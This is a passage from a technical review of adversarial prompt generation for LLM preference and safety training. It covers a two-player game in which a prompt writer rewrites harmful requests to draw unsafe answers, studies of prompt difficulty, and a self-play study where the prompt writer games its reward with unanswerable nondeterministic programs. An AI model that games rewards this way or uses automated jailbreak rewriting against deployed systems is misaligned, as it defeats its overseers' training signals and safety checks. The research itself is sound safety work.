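Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games*, train the prompt writer as well as the responder. The prompt writer $\mu$ earns more when the responder $\pi$ does badly and when its prompts are unlike earlier ones:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\mu}\;\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta_{\text{div}} R_{\text{div}}(x)\Big]$$

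The diversity reward combines overlap in wording with similarity in meaning:

$$R_{\text{div}}(x) = -\frac12\Big(\frac15\sum_{n=1}^{5}\text{self-BLEU}_n(x) + \sum_{x'}\cos(e_x, e_{x'})\Big)$$

Here self-BLEU compares the new prompt with all the earlier ones, using sequences of up to five words. The second sum runs over the embeddings of the same earlier prompts. As printed, the formula gives meaning far more weight than wording. With 1,000 earlier prompts and an average similarity of 0.3, the second sum would be 300, while the wording term cannot exceed 1. The formula may be missing a division by the number of prompts.

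The experiments concern safety. The prompt writer rewrites requests for harmful content to make an unsafe answer more likely, and the reward is a classifier's estimate that the answer is safe. Both players are 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models. They train in turns, 200 steps for the responder and then 400 for the prompt writer, and a KL penalty keeps each close to its previous version. The method scores each response separately, so it doesn't collect preference pairs during the game.

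The diversity reward is meant to stop the prompt writer from using only the prompt on which the responder earns the lowest reward, which is what happens without a term for variety. Zheng and colleagues prove that the average policies approach a Nash equilibrium, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds. For the theory, they replace the diversity reward with an entropy bonus of weight $\eta$. At equilibrium, the prompt writer then uses each prompt $x$ in proportion to $e^{-V(x)/\eta}$, where $V(x)$ is the responder's average reward on it. With $\eta = 0.1$, a prompt on which the responder averages 0.1 less than on another appears 2.7 times as often as the other, but both remain in use.

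### Removing the diversity terms

The table shows how often each model gave unsafe answers to prompts from three test sets. Ordinary RLHF used a fixed set of training prompts.

| Training | Anthropic red-teaming prompts | BeaverTails | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 30.2% | 34.2% | 37.5% |
| RLHF with fixed prompts | 10.9% | 8.3% | 24.1% |
| Game without diversity terms | 9.3% | 7.8% | 21.9% |
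| Game with diversity terms | 4.5% | 3.4% | 14.4% |

Without the diversity terms, the game was barely better than fixed prompts. Its advantage on BeaverTails was about three of the 700 test prompts. Adding the terms reduced unsafe answers by a further 4 to 8 percentage points, roughly three to nine times the improvement from the game alone. On a separate test with disguised harmful requests, the rate of unsafe answers fell from 16.7 per cent with RLHF to 15.4 with the plain game and 10.4 with the diversity terms. Zheng and colleagues explain that the prompt writer in the plain game settles on a single pattern of highly provocative prompts, so the responder learns little about other kinds.

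On the Anthropic collection, the diversity terms raised the variety of the rewritten prompts from 0.52 to 0.70 on a combined scale of wording and meaning. These prompts also worked slightly better against three other models, drawing unsafe answers 48.6 per cent of the time instead of 45.1. When the prompt writer trained against a responder that never changed, the same terms raised variety more, from 0.52 to 0.88, but lowered the success rate from 37.7 to 33.6 per cent. Variety seems to have helped only when the responder was also improving.

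The strength of the terms also matters. Zheng and colleagues tried weights of 0, 1, 5 and 10, and a moderate one worked best. In their 2025 version, they also checked that the safer responder could still hold a useful conversation. It scored 6.22 out of ten on MT-Bench, compared with 6.11 for RLHF and 6.02 for the plain game. MT-Bench contains few, if any, harmless requests that look harmful, so a model that had learned to refuse those could still score well.

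### Hard prompts and hopeless prompts

Ye and colleagues object to rewarding the prompt writer for low scores, because the lowest scores may come from prompts that nobody could answer well. Suppose the responder averages 0.5 on one prompt, where the best possible answer would earn 0.9, and 0.2 on another, where 0.2 is the best possible score. A prompt writer rewarded for low scores would choose the second prompt, on which the responder cannot improve. If it were rewarded for regret, the gap between the best possible score and the responder's average, it would choose the first, where that gap is 0.4. The objection is much stronger for general questions than for safety training, where a polite refusal is a safe answer to almost any harmful request.

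Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, tested whether prompts whose responses score low make good preference data. They sampled ten responses to each UltraFeedback prompt and classed prompts with a lower mean reward as harder. They then trained with DPO on pairs made from the best and worst of five responses. The table shows length-corrected win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2.0 for the hardest quarter of prompts and for equally large random samples of the rest.

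| Starting model | Before training | Hardest quarter | Easier prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, before preference training | 18.1 | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.6 | 26.0 | 28.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 23.8 | 34.3 | 34.8 |

Hard prompts still improved every model, but they helped two of the three less than easier prompts did. The gap nearly vanished for the third, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to the model's greater capacity, but the Tulu model is the same size and also derives from Llama 3.1, so the difference more likely comes from the training each had already received. Whether a prompt is too hard depends on the responder, which is a reason to choose prompts during training rather than in advance.

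Keeping only the easiest 30 per cent of prompts raised Tulu's AlpacaEval score to 38.9 per cent, compared with 34.4 for the full collection and 33.5 for a random 30 per cent. That gain may be overstated, because the researchers also used AlpacaEval to compare several cut-offs. On Arena-Hard, the easy prompts beat the full collection by only 1.3 points for Tulu and 1.9 for Mistral. Two remedies for the hard prompts failed: training on easy prompts before hard ones, and finding better preferred responses, even with the help of a much larger model.

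Mean reward is an awkward measure of difficulty. Reward models learn from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, and adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change which answers win. One prompt can therefore score higher than another without being easier. Eva avoids this problem by using the gap between scores for the same prompt, which cancels the constant. In this case the mean rewards still seem to carry some information about difficulty, since they agreed with GPT-4o's difficulty ratings, sorted into four levels, more than 85 per cent of the time.

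The study is therefore evidence against choosing prompts for low rewards, but not against eva. A prompt with a low mean reward can still have a large reward gap, as when four answers fail and one succeeds, and Xiao and colleagues did not test the effects of mean and gap separately.

### What happens when useless prompts get through

A prompt writer can also produce prompts that have no sensible answer. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence on this in *Survive or Collapse*. They studied programming tasks with checkable answers, not human preferences, so their results apply to preference data only by analogy.

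One player writes a short Python program and an input, and the other predicts what the program will print. A single 4-billion-parameter model plays both parts. The prompt writer's reward is the share of attempts that fail, much as in Zheng and colleagues' game. The responder's reward depends either on the true output or on how many of its 16 attempts give the same answer. A filter runs each program twice and admits it to the training data only if it works and prints the same output both times.

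A repeat of the experiment used a toy language whose expressions always produce exactly one whole number. The table shows the range of accuracy across different rewards for the prompt writer.

| Training | Python | Toy language |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 53% |
| Filter on, either reward for the responder | 67–71% | 60–63% |
| Filter off, reward for the true output | 0.2–0.6% | 50–58% |
| Filter off, reward for agreement | 0.2–0.7% | 18–38% |

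Training worked under every reward with the filter, but without it Python accuracy fell almost to zero, even when the responder's reward depended on the true output. The prompt writer had begun to produce programs whose output changes from run to run. Nobody can reliably predict such output, so the prompt writer gets a high reward for these programs while the responder learns nothing from them.

When rewarded for agreement, the responder learned to give the same answer every time, right or wrong. Pu and colleagues found that this happened faster if the prompt writer's reward used the true output. They suggest that such a prompt writer produces tidier programs, on which the 16 attempts agree more easily.

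The claim that no reward is enough without the filter holds for Python but needs qualifying for the toy language. There, rewarding the true output left accuracy near or slightly above its starting level, because the language rules out ambiguous programs.

When the filter let through 5 per cent of the faulty programs, accuracy stayed at about 67 per cent, but the gap between the responder's agreement reward and its true accuracy on the training tasks grew from 0.16 to 0.44, damage that accuracy alone would not have revealed. Accuracy was still 65 per cent with a 20 per cent leak but fell to 0.4 per cent with a 40 per cent leak. In another run, the filter was strict for 150 steps and then leaked 5 per cent. Accuracy fell to 48 per cent, compared with 69 per cent when the filter was strict throughout. Oddly, this late leak did more harm than the same leak from the start, so results may vary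 considerably between runs.

Even with the strict filter, learning stalled once the responder had exhausted the stored tasks. Late in training, fewer than 1 per cent of the prompt writer's tasks entered the training data. Pu and colleagues attribute this to the prompt writer's limited ability to invent new problems of suitable difficulty, not to the filter. Leaking did not help. The share of tasks entering the data rose only in runs where the responder had already collapsed, and the strict filter gave the highest accuracy late in training on both measures.

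Preference training has no check equivalent to running a program. The nearest substitute might be to have the judge compare the same two responses twice and discard prompts where its verdicts conflict. This would remove some meaningless prompts, but it would not catch a judge that is consistently wrong, such as a reward model that always gives a padded answer 30 points.

### Can varied prompts replace varied responses?

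They can do so only in part, because a label on two near-identical answers adds almost nothing, however unusual the question.

Sampling two answers to each of 1,000 prompts from the policy that pads 99 per cent of its answers gives about 20 pairs with one long and one short answer. Sampling the second answer from the reference policy with the opposite habits gives about 980 such pairs. Getting that many from the first policy alone would take nearly 50,000 prompts.

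Choosing prompts well could work better than simply adding more of them. If the prompt writer found a type of question to which the policy wrote each length half the time, about 2,000 such prompts would be enough. These prompts help by making the responses vary. The judge's verdicts on them would also improve answers to ordinary prompts, but only if the reward model treats length the same way for both. Treating it the same way may be wrong when some questions deserve a long answer.

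Eva depends on variation among the sampled responses, because its score is zero for any prompt whose responses all earn the same reward. If the responder no longer produces a good style at all, Eva cannot use the score to find prompts where that style would win. A separate sampler or an exploration bonus could restore the style, but rewriting a question will do so only by chance.

The experiments do not compare the two kinds of variety at an equal number of labels. Xiao and colleagues' test with Tulu comes closest. Choosing the preferred response to hard prompts from 20 samples instead of five did not help, but changing which prompts the model trained on did. Because that improvement came from keeping fewer prompts, it is evidence that suitable prompts help, but not that varied prompts do.

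Varied responses cannot replace varied prompts. In Zheng and colleagues' game, the prompt writer stopped making some kinds of request, and the responder remained weak against them. More answers to the same repetitive requests would not have exposed those weaknesses.
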